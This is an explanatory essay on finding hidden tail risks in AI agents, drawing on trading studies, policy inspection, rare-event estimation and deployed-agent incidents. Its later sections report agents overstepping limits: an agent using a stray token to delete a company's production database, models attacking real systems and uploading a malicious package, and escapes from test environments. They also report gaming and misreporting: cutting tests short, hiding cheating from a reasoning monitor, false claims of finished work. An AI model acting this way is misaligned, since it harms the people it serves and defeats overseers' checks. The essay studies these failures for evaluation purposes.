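The average model traded $20,900 to $35,200 of options per announcement, a large amount for an account that started with $50,000. Not all of this was necessarily at risk at once, but options often expire worthless, so an agent could lose a large part of its account. Each model lost between 17% and 31% of the account on its worst announcement.

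The returns showed the reverse of the feared pattern. In the one-day task, every model lost money on most days. Across the two short-term tasks, Luo and colleagues counted 38 extreme gains and only five extreme losses. GPT-OSS-120B had an average daily return of 0.14% but a median of −3.20%, so a few very good days raised the average.

### Splitting profit by source of risk

The same pattern appears when Luo and colleagues divide the agents' profits by source. Over a short time, the change in an option's value is approximately

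δ × ΔS + ½ × γ × (ΔS)² + θ × Δt + ν × Δσ,

where S is the share price, t is time and σ is the volatility that option prices imply.

- Delta (δ) measures a bet on the direction of the price.
- Gamma (γ) measures a bet on large moves, which have the same effect in either direction because the formula squares them.
- Theta (θ) measures the effect of time passing.
- Vega (ν) measures a bet on volatility.

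In the one-day task, GPT-OSS-120B made an average of about $14 per day. It gained $73 from direction, $211 from large moves and $32 from volatility, and lost $271 from time passing and $31 from everything else.

All eight models gained from large price moves and lost as time passed, as buyers of options do. An agent that sells unprotected options has the opposite exposure, earning a little each day and losing when the price moves a long way. An evaluator can see this exposure in a calm market, long before a large move causes a loss. Lo's put-selling fund would have shown it from the first month.

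The formula works only for small changes, and in the earnings task prices often jumped overnight. The part the formula could not explain averaged as much as −$31,340 per announcement for one model. That model's actual average loss was about $600. The data were also poor, because most recorded option prices changed in fewer than one minute in ten.

Local measures such as delta and gamma can also miss the difference between a protected and an unprotected trade. When the share price is well above $100, the $95 put has little effect on either measure, so the two trades look almost the same. To find the exposure, an evaluator has to revalue the whole position at share prices of $80, $50 and zero.

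### Rules that ruled out the feared pattern

*LiveOption* gives weak evidence about whether language models would sell unprotected options if they could. The shareholding and earnings tasks prohibited such sales, and the one-day task did not include them in its list of permitted trades. Luo and colleagues also did not train the models on trading returns, so nothing had rewarded the agents for finding a strategy with small, steady gains.

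The trades that did involve selling look more like tail-risk strategies. The table combines the one-day trades of all eight models, counting each option contract separately and classifying it by the agent's first order.

| First order | Trades | Trades that made money | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a call | 2,054 | 32% | −$21,400 |
| Buy a put | 2,359 | 37% | +$5,500 |
| Sell a call | 394 | 56% | −$3,900 |
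| Sell a put | 497 | 63% | +$3,600 |

Selling options was profitable far more often than buying them, but selling calls still lost money overall. MiniMax-M3 made a profit on 59% of the calls it sold, yet its average loss was about five times its average gain. Many of these sales were probably one half of a spread, so the table doesn't show how much protection the agents had.

The position records also revealed problems that an evaluator looking at returns would have had little reason to notice. Agents sometimes sent the same closing order twice. If an agent owns one contract and sends two orders to sell it, it ends up having sold a contract it doesn't own. Luo and colleagues replayed the trades with a guard against this error, and the guard intervened in 93 of 816 one-day sessions, including 43 of the 102 sessions for Qwen3-235B. It changed no model's average return by more than 0.3 percentage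 points.

On four of the five assets, Llama-3.3-70B was missing some or all of the shares it was supposed to protect for 58 to 246 of the 250 trading days, depending on the asset. Its returns and drawdowns are therefore weak evidence of how well it used options for protection, even though it seemed to protect its shares well. Its average maximum drawdown (the largest fall in an account's value from an earlier peak) was 6.9 points smaller than that of simply holding the shares.

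### Removing one input at a time

A list of positions shows what an agent has done, but not which information kept it from doing something worse. To find out, Luo and colleagues removed one input at a time and reran the same cases. They used three of the eight models, with 24 cases per model for each change. The table shows the average results for three of the changes in the one-day task.

| Removed | Trades per day | Maximum drawdown | Change in average return |
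|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the agent's own portfolio | 29.5 → 16.1 | 4.4% → 12.4% | +2.4 points |
| Written rules of the task | 29.5 → 30.7 | 4.4% → 4.5% | +0.3 points |
| Delta and similar measures, and price data at several time scales | 29.5 → 4.4 | 4.4% → 1.0% | +0.3 points |

Without information about their own portfolios, the agents traded about half as often, but their average maximum drawdown almost tripled, and it rose for all three models. None of the changes in return was statistically significant. An evaluator who compared only average returns might have preferred the agents that couldn't see what they owned. The median change in return was negative for all three models, so a few large gains had again raised the average.

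Operators should plan for the portfolio data to stop arriving. The agent may then keep trading with much larger swings in its account, and its average return may not show the change. The test covers only missing data, and an agent might react differently to outdated data.

Drawdown also needs to be read alongside how much an agent trades. The agents in the bottom row had smaller drawdowns because they had almost stopped trading, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no trades on 96% of days. The written rules, by contrast, had little effect on drawdown, perhaps because separate software continued to check every order.

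### A hedge that was also a bet

An agent can improve its score on a tail measure and still have an exposure that the score doesn't show. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to manage the risk of a market maker, a firm that buys options from clients and sells options to them. The standard method, delta hedging, brings the firm's total delta to zero by buying or selling the underlying index. Each day, the agent chose how much of this hedge to hold.

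The researchers trained the agent on S&P 500 prices from 1996 to 2017 to improve CVaR at α = 5%, the average result in the worst 5% of episodes. In 40-day test episodes from January 2018 to August 2023, the agent's CVaR was −77.7, compared with −80.2 for the standard hedge, a 3.1% smaller tail loss.

Inspecting the agent's positions showed that it tended to buy too little of the index when the standard hedge required buying, but hedged almost fully when the standard hedge required selling. This left the firm with an average delta of −5.7, so it gained when the market fell and lost when the market rose.

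| Market during the episode | Average delta | CVaR, 5%, learned hedge | CVaR, 5%, standard hedge | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −7.1 | −184.0 | −201.9 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calm and falling | −7.5 | −64.6 | −67.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Calm and rising | −5.0 | −54.7 | −50.9 | 7.4% larger |
| Volatile and rising | −3.4 | −134.6 | −122.5 | 9.9% larger |
| All | −5.7 | −77.7 | −80.2 | 3.1% smaller |

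The test period included the COVID-19 crash of 2020 and the long decline of 2022, both of which favoured this position, but a rise in the index would work against it. The study sets the index to 10 at the start of each episode, so a 10% rise is one point. With a delta of −5.7, the firm would lose about 5.7 more on that rise than it would with the standard hedge. If the index rose 20% within 40 days, the extra loss would be about 11.4, or 14% of the standard hedge's average tail loss.

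A long, steady rise would be less dramatic but could cost more in total. If the index rose 3% in every episode, the position would cost about 1.7 each time, with no crash to offset the loss. In the test, which included rises and falls, the learned hedge cost an average of 0.65 per episode. These are rough estimates, because the policy adjusts its position as prices change.

The limits on the agent's actions allow much larger exposures. It can hold anything from −0.2 to 2 times the standard hedge. At −0.2, the firm has 20% more exposure to the index than with no hedge. At 2, the exposure is as large as with no hedge, but in the opposite direction. The agent usually stays near the standard hedge, but its average positions don't guarantee that it will stay there at prices unlike any in its training data.

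Chen and colleagues also compared the agent with a rule that always held the agent's average bet against the market. The agent beat this rule by 1.2 points and the standard hedge by 2.5, so about half of its advantage over the hedge came from the average bet. The total advantage is also uncertain, because all the test episodes come from one stretch of history and many overlap. The more cautious of the study's two confidence intervals runs from −2.1 to +8.1 points, so it includes zero.

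The position is closer to buying insurance than to selling it, so this is not the usual kind of hidden tail-risk strategy. But a developer who saw only the improved CVaR might think the agent had learned to hedge better in general, when much of the benefit depended on markets falling.

### A procedure for other agents

Evaluators can use the same approach outside finance:

1. List what the agent has committed its owner to, including open positions, promises, permissions it has granted and actions that nobody can undo.
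2. Name the conditions that could make each commitment costly, and calculate the loss under each condition.
3. Remove the agent's inputs one at a time, run the same tasks again, and record how its actions and exposure change.
4. Compare the results with those of a simple alternative, such as a protected version of the same trade or a fixed rule.

The first step requires detailed records of what the agent did, which published studies often leave out. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents in real or simulated markets, and only 47 specified how the agents' orders were carried out.

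Suppose a software agent converts customer databases to a new format and overwrites the originals. A careful agent spends two minutes checking for a recent backup and makes one if necessary. Another agent never checks. The table gives invented but plausible losses, in hours of work, for a conversion that fails halfway.

| State of the backup before the task | Agent that checks | Agent that never checks |
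|---|---|---|
| Recent | 1 | 1 |
| A week old | 1 | 40 |
| Missing | 1 | 2,000 |
| Recent, but impossible to restore | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If most conversions succeed and nearly every database has a recent backup, the agent that never checks will look slightly better because it saves two minutes per task. A loss of 2,000 hours equals the time saved on 60,000 tasks. So, leaving aside old backups, skipping the check has the better average unless a conversion fails and there is no backup more than about once in 60,000 tasks. No practical test of completed conversions would measure a rate that low, but the table shows the 2,000-hour loss without any testing.

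The last row shows that the careful agent is exposed too, because it checks that a backup exists but not that the backup works. To reduce that exposure, the agent would have to restore the backup somewhere safe before overwriting the original.

For the third step, the evaluator can run the task in a disposable copy of the system, once with the backup and once without it. The careful agent will find no backup in the second run and make one, while the other agent will issue the same commands both times. Unchanged behaviour is the warning sign in this test, whereas with the trading agents a change in behaviour showed that they depended on an input.

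Repeating the test also helps to distinguish a strategy from an occasional mistake. An agent that skips the backup once in 20 runs has probably made a mistake, while one that skips it every time is following a strategy.

An operator can then reduce the exposure without retraining the agent. If the database system kept the original for 30 days after every conversion, the loss in all four rows would fall to about an hour. Like the protective put, that safeguard caps the loss, and the agent can't skip it to save time.

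### Conditions that nobody lists and losses that nobody can price

Options are unusually easy to inspect, because the contract specifies the payment and a single share price determines the result at expiry. Even in finance, a list of current positions can mislead. Lo's second imaginary fund held only ordinary shares, and its risk came from its rule of buying more as prices fell. To find that kind of exposure, an evaluator has to run the policy through a falling market and add up the commitments it makes.

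Small exposures can also add up. An agent that holds 1,000 bull put spreads on the same share can lose $400 on each, or $400,000 in total, because one fall in the price affects them all. The evaluator should therefore calculate the loss on the agent's whole portfolio under each condition, instead of checking one trade at a time. Only three of the 26 systems in Wang and Saxena's survey enforced limits on the whole portfolio.

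The list of conditions may also be incomplete, which is a more basic problem. The database table lists four states of the backup but not the other systems that use the database. If a hospital's medication system depends on it, an hour without data could harm patients. An evaluator who doesn't know about that connection will put the loss at one hour of work in three of the four rows.

Once someone discovers the connection, the evaluator still has to compare lost hours with injured patients, without a market price to relate the two. Evaluators can sometimes choose between agents without weighing the losses this way. The agent that checks for backups loses no more than the other agent in any row of the table, so it is the better choice for anyone who can spare two minutes, regardless of how likely the losses are or how much they matter. But the learned hedge does better than the standard one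 in falling markets and worse in rising ones, so choosing between them requires judging how likely each kind of market is and how much each loss matters.

Removing inputs has a similar limit, because the evaluator has to think of each change before testing it. A policy might respond dangerously to a rare combination of inputs that nobody has tried, and its past actions may give no sign of this. Finding such a response before it occurs would require looking inside the policy.

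## Inspecting the inside of a policy

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value Q(s, a) that estimates the return that will follow from taking action a in situation s. If the values of the available actions are far apart, the choice matters a great deal. An evaluator with only ten minutes to watch an agent can use these values to decide which moments to watch.

### Watching the decisions that matter most

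Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, defined the importance of a situation as

highest Q − lowest Q,

taken over the actions available. Their program ran an agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five short clips around the most important moments. They made clips of three agents, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, and asked 40 people to pick the better of two agents without seeing the scores.

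The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with the important clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading, probably because the best agent took more risks early on. People were poor judges of how much they had learned. In one comparison, they made much better choices with the important clips than with random ones but felt no more confident.

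The scores had already ranked these agents correctly, so the study doesn't show that clips can reveal a hidden risk. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) came closer to showing this in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They trained two policies to drive on a simulated highway. One crashed about once every 700 time steps and the other once every 640, but the second also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first handled well.

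Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only people who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the weaker policy. They also rated the weaker policy as less trustworthy, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

So critical states helped people notice a weakness that barely showed in the crash rates, although the researchers already knew about it. Worryingly, people who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control of either policy than people in the other two groups, so the method increased trust in the weaker policy too.

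An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that viewers are likely to miss omissions from a set of critical states. In it, 72 people saw either invented sets of critical states for the game Pong or just a win rate. People trusted a policy much less after seeing it choose a wrong action, but not significantly less when the set left out an important situation.

A summary of the agent's policy would probably leave out the situation that reveals a hidden tail-risk strategy. Suppose a coding agent trained only on systems with good backups learned a value of 1.00 for deleting a file immediately and 0.99 for checking first. If those are its only options, the importance of the decision is 0.01, and no summary would include it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure depends on the agent's own value estimates, and suggest combining estimates from several agents. That would help here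 only if another agent had encountered a missing backup.

### Reading the predicted tail

Importance can also be low when the agent's Q-values account for the loss. Suppose one action always returns 1, and another returns 2 in 95% of cases and −18 in the other 5%. Both average 1, so the difference in Q is zero.

A distributional critic, which predicts quantiles of the return, would distinguish the two actions. It would predict a CVaR at 5% of 1.00 for the first action and −18 for the second. An evaluator could list the situations where the chosen action's predicted CVaR is far below its predicted average, then run tests from those situations.

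As with agent B, however, a critic trained on data without a loss won't predict one. If every database in training had a backup, the critic will predict good returns for deleting from a database without one, if the two kinds of database look alike to it. In a situation unlike any in the data, the prediction could be too high or too low, because training hasn't corrected it there.

Developers can train several critics and flag situations where their predictions disagree. This can catch unfamiliar situations, but it will miss those that look familiar and have a hidden difference, because all the critics will make the same wrong prediction.

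None of the experiments with distributional critics described so far tested whether inspecting the critic reveals a failure that scores had missed. Tetteh and Fleming used quantile critics to train policies, not to find failures in them. The best related evidence comes from Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor, but it learned from the failures of weaker agents, and a critic trained on a record without losses has no such failures to learn from.

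### Turning a network into a decision tree

Another option is to replace the neural network with something a computer can check completely. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate a neural policy:

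1. Run the neural policy and record its action in each situation.
2. Fit a tree to the records, giving more weight to situations where the network's Q-values imply that a wrong action would be costly.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the rest, fit a new tree, and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

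The weighting keeps the trees small. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while an earlier imitation method needed 7,967.

The most informative test used a simpler Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played 50 games perfectly. Bastani and colleagues then wrote the ball's motion and the tree's rules as linear inequalities. They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and does not return there within 40 steps.

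The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers fixed this in two separate ways, by adding one rule to the tree and by making the paddle slightly longer. After each fix, the solver proved that the player never loses. Every check took less than five seconds. Fifty perfect games, by comparison, could show only that the failure rate was below about 6%.

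Inspection found a failure that a perfect score had missed, but the failure was in the tree. The original network handled that ball correctly, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it failed on others. The proof is useful to a developer who deploys the tree, but one who deploys the network learns little from it, because each may have flaws that the other lacks. If a rare situation never came up while VIPER was collecting records, the tree won't reflect how the network responds to it.

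In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, both the network and the tree that imitated it earned perfect scores, but neither was stable, as neither was guaranteed to bring the pole to rest upright. The score required only that the pole not fall too far. Getting a provably stable tree required imitating a different controller.

### What formal checking can cover

In 2018, checking a neural network directly was slow. Bastani and colleagues measured how much a situation in Atari Pong could change before a policy switched to another action. Checking a decision tree took just under three seconds per situation. Checking a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of five situations, and the tool had no answer for the fifth after an hour.

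Tools for checking networks have improved since then. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition several years running from 2021, can check some networks with millions of parameters. These tools are still usually used to check narrow properties, such as whether any small change to an image could alter its label, or whether a small controller keeps a machine stable. No comparable proof covers a language-model agent working in a company's systems. Such a proof would require a mathematical description of those systems and of every outcome that counts as harm.

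A proof, like a test in a simulator, covers only the conditions someone has included. One proof for the pole task covers ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

Trees are not always easy for people to read either. VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can't work through a deep tree unaided, even though a computer can always list the rules behind the tree's action.

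### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

The solver in the Pong test had to produce a specific ball that the paddle would miss. For a large network, such an input may exist but be practically impossible to find. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure instead.

The proposal assumes a detector C that returns 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For a model M and inputs x from a distribution D, the target is

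P(C(M(x)) = 1).

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The simplest version of the method describes the first layer's activations with a bell curve in many dimensions, calculates the bell curve that best fits the next layer's activations, and repeats this step until it reaches the output. The method estimates the probability from the last curve and never runs the model on an individual input.

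The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this could work for very rare events. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, whereas observing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸.

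This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The layer-by-layer method can wrongly assume independence, as in an example from the Center. A network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input. The second layer computes the same property again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, but the method discards how the first answer was computed, so it treats both answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability that they match.

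This approach might eventually help with agents that behave well only when they recognise a test. Such an agent will occasionally mistake a test for real use, which makes its probability of catastrophe higher than an honest agent's even if no test catches the mistake. But the estimate depends on D. If the agent is waiting for an event that the testers don't know about and can't simulate, D may give that event no weight. The Center acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build a suitable detector, and that its methods had not beaten importance sampling.

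### Searching for inputs against extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton ran the comparison behind that last admission. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, including Python code and Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as most likely to come next. They first ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to measure the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

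Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that favoured the target token and reweighted the results. The other two extrapolated from the model's internals. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition or QLD, works as follows:

1. Record the activations just before the output for n ordinary inputs.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other, one of which points towards the target token.
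3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Count the share of these in which the target token comes out on top.

With 65,536 inputs, step 3 gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect events that the original sample would almost certainly miss. But two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, in which case some of the combinations are unrealistic.

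Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. QLD did better than the fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token and its strongest rival. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Wu and Hilton measured error with a formula that depends on the true probability p and the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7 and one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, so the formula penalises underestimates more. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers.

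Nobody has those answers for a real rare failure, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison in 2026 without the adjustment. It also added a method that applies splitting to the activations instead of the text. Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones.

| Method | Typical error for the rarest tokens |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Often returns zero because it finds no input that works |
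| QLD | Too high |
| Splitting on activations | Closer to correct on average, but with more scatter |

The best method now depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. The original advantage of importance sampling therefore depended heavily on an adjustment that a developer couldn't make in practice.

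Neither study discovered an unknown risk. The researchers picked the tokens after measuring how often each one occurred. A developer worried about a single token could block it, but an agent's dangerous action usually takes many tokens and depends on what happens outside the model. Activation methods are still worth pursuing because they can work when a search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy because the hash behaves like a random function.

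### Better than sampling, on random networks

As Hilton describes, the Center's researchers have since moved from language models to simpler networks, where they have outperformed sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied basic networks with random weights. Their method extends the bell-curve approach by tracking, besides the mean and covariance of each layer's activations, further quantities called cumulants, which measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve.

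In one test, the rare event was a unit inside a four-layer network exceeding a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, while that many samples would contain no such event 99% of the time. The method still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to roughly one in 50 million.

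Random networks are untrained, so they have no strategies to hide. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complicated patterns in the activations much more important, and the method does not identify which ones to track. The Center hopes to build up that information alongside training, one update at a time, but has not yet shown that this works. Depth is also a difficulty, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

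If the method did extend to trained networks, developers could use it in training as well as testing. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer could train a network to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster that had never occurred in any batch. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

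### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives evaluators evidence that other policies don't provide. If a coding agent writes that a backup probably exists and that checking would waste time, an evaluator can see directly that the agent is taking a risk.

Reading agents' reasoning has exposed strategies that earned high scores by cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read the reasoning of another as it learned to write code. Some of the agents found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program before all the tests could run. These attempts counted as successes, but the agents often described the trick in their reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught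 far more of this cheating than one that saw only the agents' actions.

The cheating was frequent, so the study is evidence about hidden strategies in general, not about rare large losses. When the researchers penalised agents for reasoning that revealed the cheating, some continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it, so a developer who trains against such reasoning can destroy the evidence of cheating.

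Models can also leave out the cause of a decision without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full reward. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is close to the case of a hidden tail-risk strategy, because training had rewarded a shortcut that the written reasoning seldom revealed. These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

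An agent that skips a check on every task may have even less reason to mention skipping it, since it may never consider whether to run the check. Reasoning that shows no sign of a gamble is therefore weak evidence of safety, though reasoning that openly describes one is strong grounds for further testing.

Running the same task with and without a backup can also test a stated reason. If the agent writes that it skipped the check because a recent backup exists, but gives the same reason when there is none, its decision didn't depend on the backup.

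## Evidence from deployed agents

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

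When the agent found that some login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent then erased the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The live data was lost, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

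Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had kept separate copies offsite, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, also reported the recovery.

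Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletion by 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

### Slip or habit?

PocketOS was exposed as soon as the token was on disk, because any program that could read the file could use the token to delete the company's data. Listing the agent's permissions would have revealed this without testing its behaviour. Determining whether the agent habitually takes such risks is harder.

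When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't verified this. That answer is consistent with either a single slip or a habit. In a similar case, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes an agent blaming its "own carelessness", which doesn't distinguish between the two either.

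Crane also lists earlier cases in which Cursor agents deleted files or ran commands against instructions. These cases make a habit more plausible, but they don't show how often such agents checked properly before deleting something.

Three records would help to settle the question:

- The complete log of the run, which would show whether the agent looked up what the volume contained before deleting it.
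- Logs of its other runs in which it deleted something or came across a token, including those that ended well.
- Repeated runs of the same model in a disposable copy of the system, starting just before the deletion.

Neither Crane's account nor Railway's includes this evidence.

### Rerunning a model from the moment of the mistake

Anthropic carried out repeated runs of this kind in a 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are not examples of ordinary use. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

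In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped attacking. When Anthropic reran the model from nearby points, it continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck rather than good judgement.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to this plan, with and without added evidence that its internet access was real. With the evidence, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as without the evidence. It abandoned that route only when told outright that the system was live. In a separate simulation of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,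 and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

These results point to a repeated tendency. In a sealed test, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody and might have earned a full score. One weakness of the evidence is that the reruns begin partway through, so the model may just be continuing what it had started. Anthropic found that a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

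The assessment also gives a reason to distrust an agent's explanation of itself. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have used a model's own words to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

### A loss wrongly blamed on an agent

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series from its production company's server. The story spread quickly to other outlets, including Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) added that the broadcaster, TV4, had moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Euronews' *Did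 an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim that AI was responsible as disputed from the first day.

TV4 investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series by mistake, that a backup had failed, and that no AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the raw footage survived. TV4 has a reputation to protect, so the server's log would be better evidence, because it should show which account issued the deletion. Based on what is public, though, the case provides no evidence about agents and doesn't belong in a list of their failures.

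### Tens of thousands of incidents and no rate

Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Axios, September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour. Unnamed sources told Mills that the cases came from both internal testing and real use. The cases included escapes from test environments and attempts to avoid monitoring, some of them unsuccessful. Most had caused no known harm.

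OpenAI told Axios that it had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in "additional safeguards and alignment improvements". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had been slower than it would have liked. Anthropic had reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where the task was impossible without escaping.

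A total like this can help investigators decide where to look, but an operator can't judge an agent's risk from it. Twenty thousand incidents would be 10% of 200,000 runs or 0.02% of 100 million. Even with the number of runs, an operator could not calculate a rate for ordinary use, because some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Public lists have a further problem, because they include only what somebody noticed and reported:

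reported incidents = runs × failure probability × share of failures reported.

Ten reported deletions could come from a million runs in which one in 50,000 fails and people report half of the failures. They could also come from a billion runs in which one in 10 million fails and people report a tenth of the failures. The failure rate in the first case is 200 times the rate in the second.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from the evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. That ratio mostly reflects how much detail each company published. METR also recorded more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests, but listed only those it found most interesting.

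Incident reports can also arrive late or remain inaccurate. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which were "critical" but had taken months to come to light, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OECD's AI-written entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" among the results, while the AI Incident Database mentions that data was recovered.

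Even when the number of runs is known, the incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of those runs gave the model little opportunity to do this kind of harm.

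### Simulating a deployment before release

An AI developer can estimate rates more directly, because it has records of ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response.
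3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another language model to count how often each known kind occurs, and treat that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same count to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. The last column gives the rate for the model that GPT-5.4 replaced.

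| Behaviour | Forecast | Actual | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it hadn't | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Supporting extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

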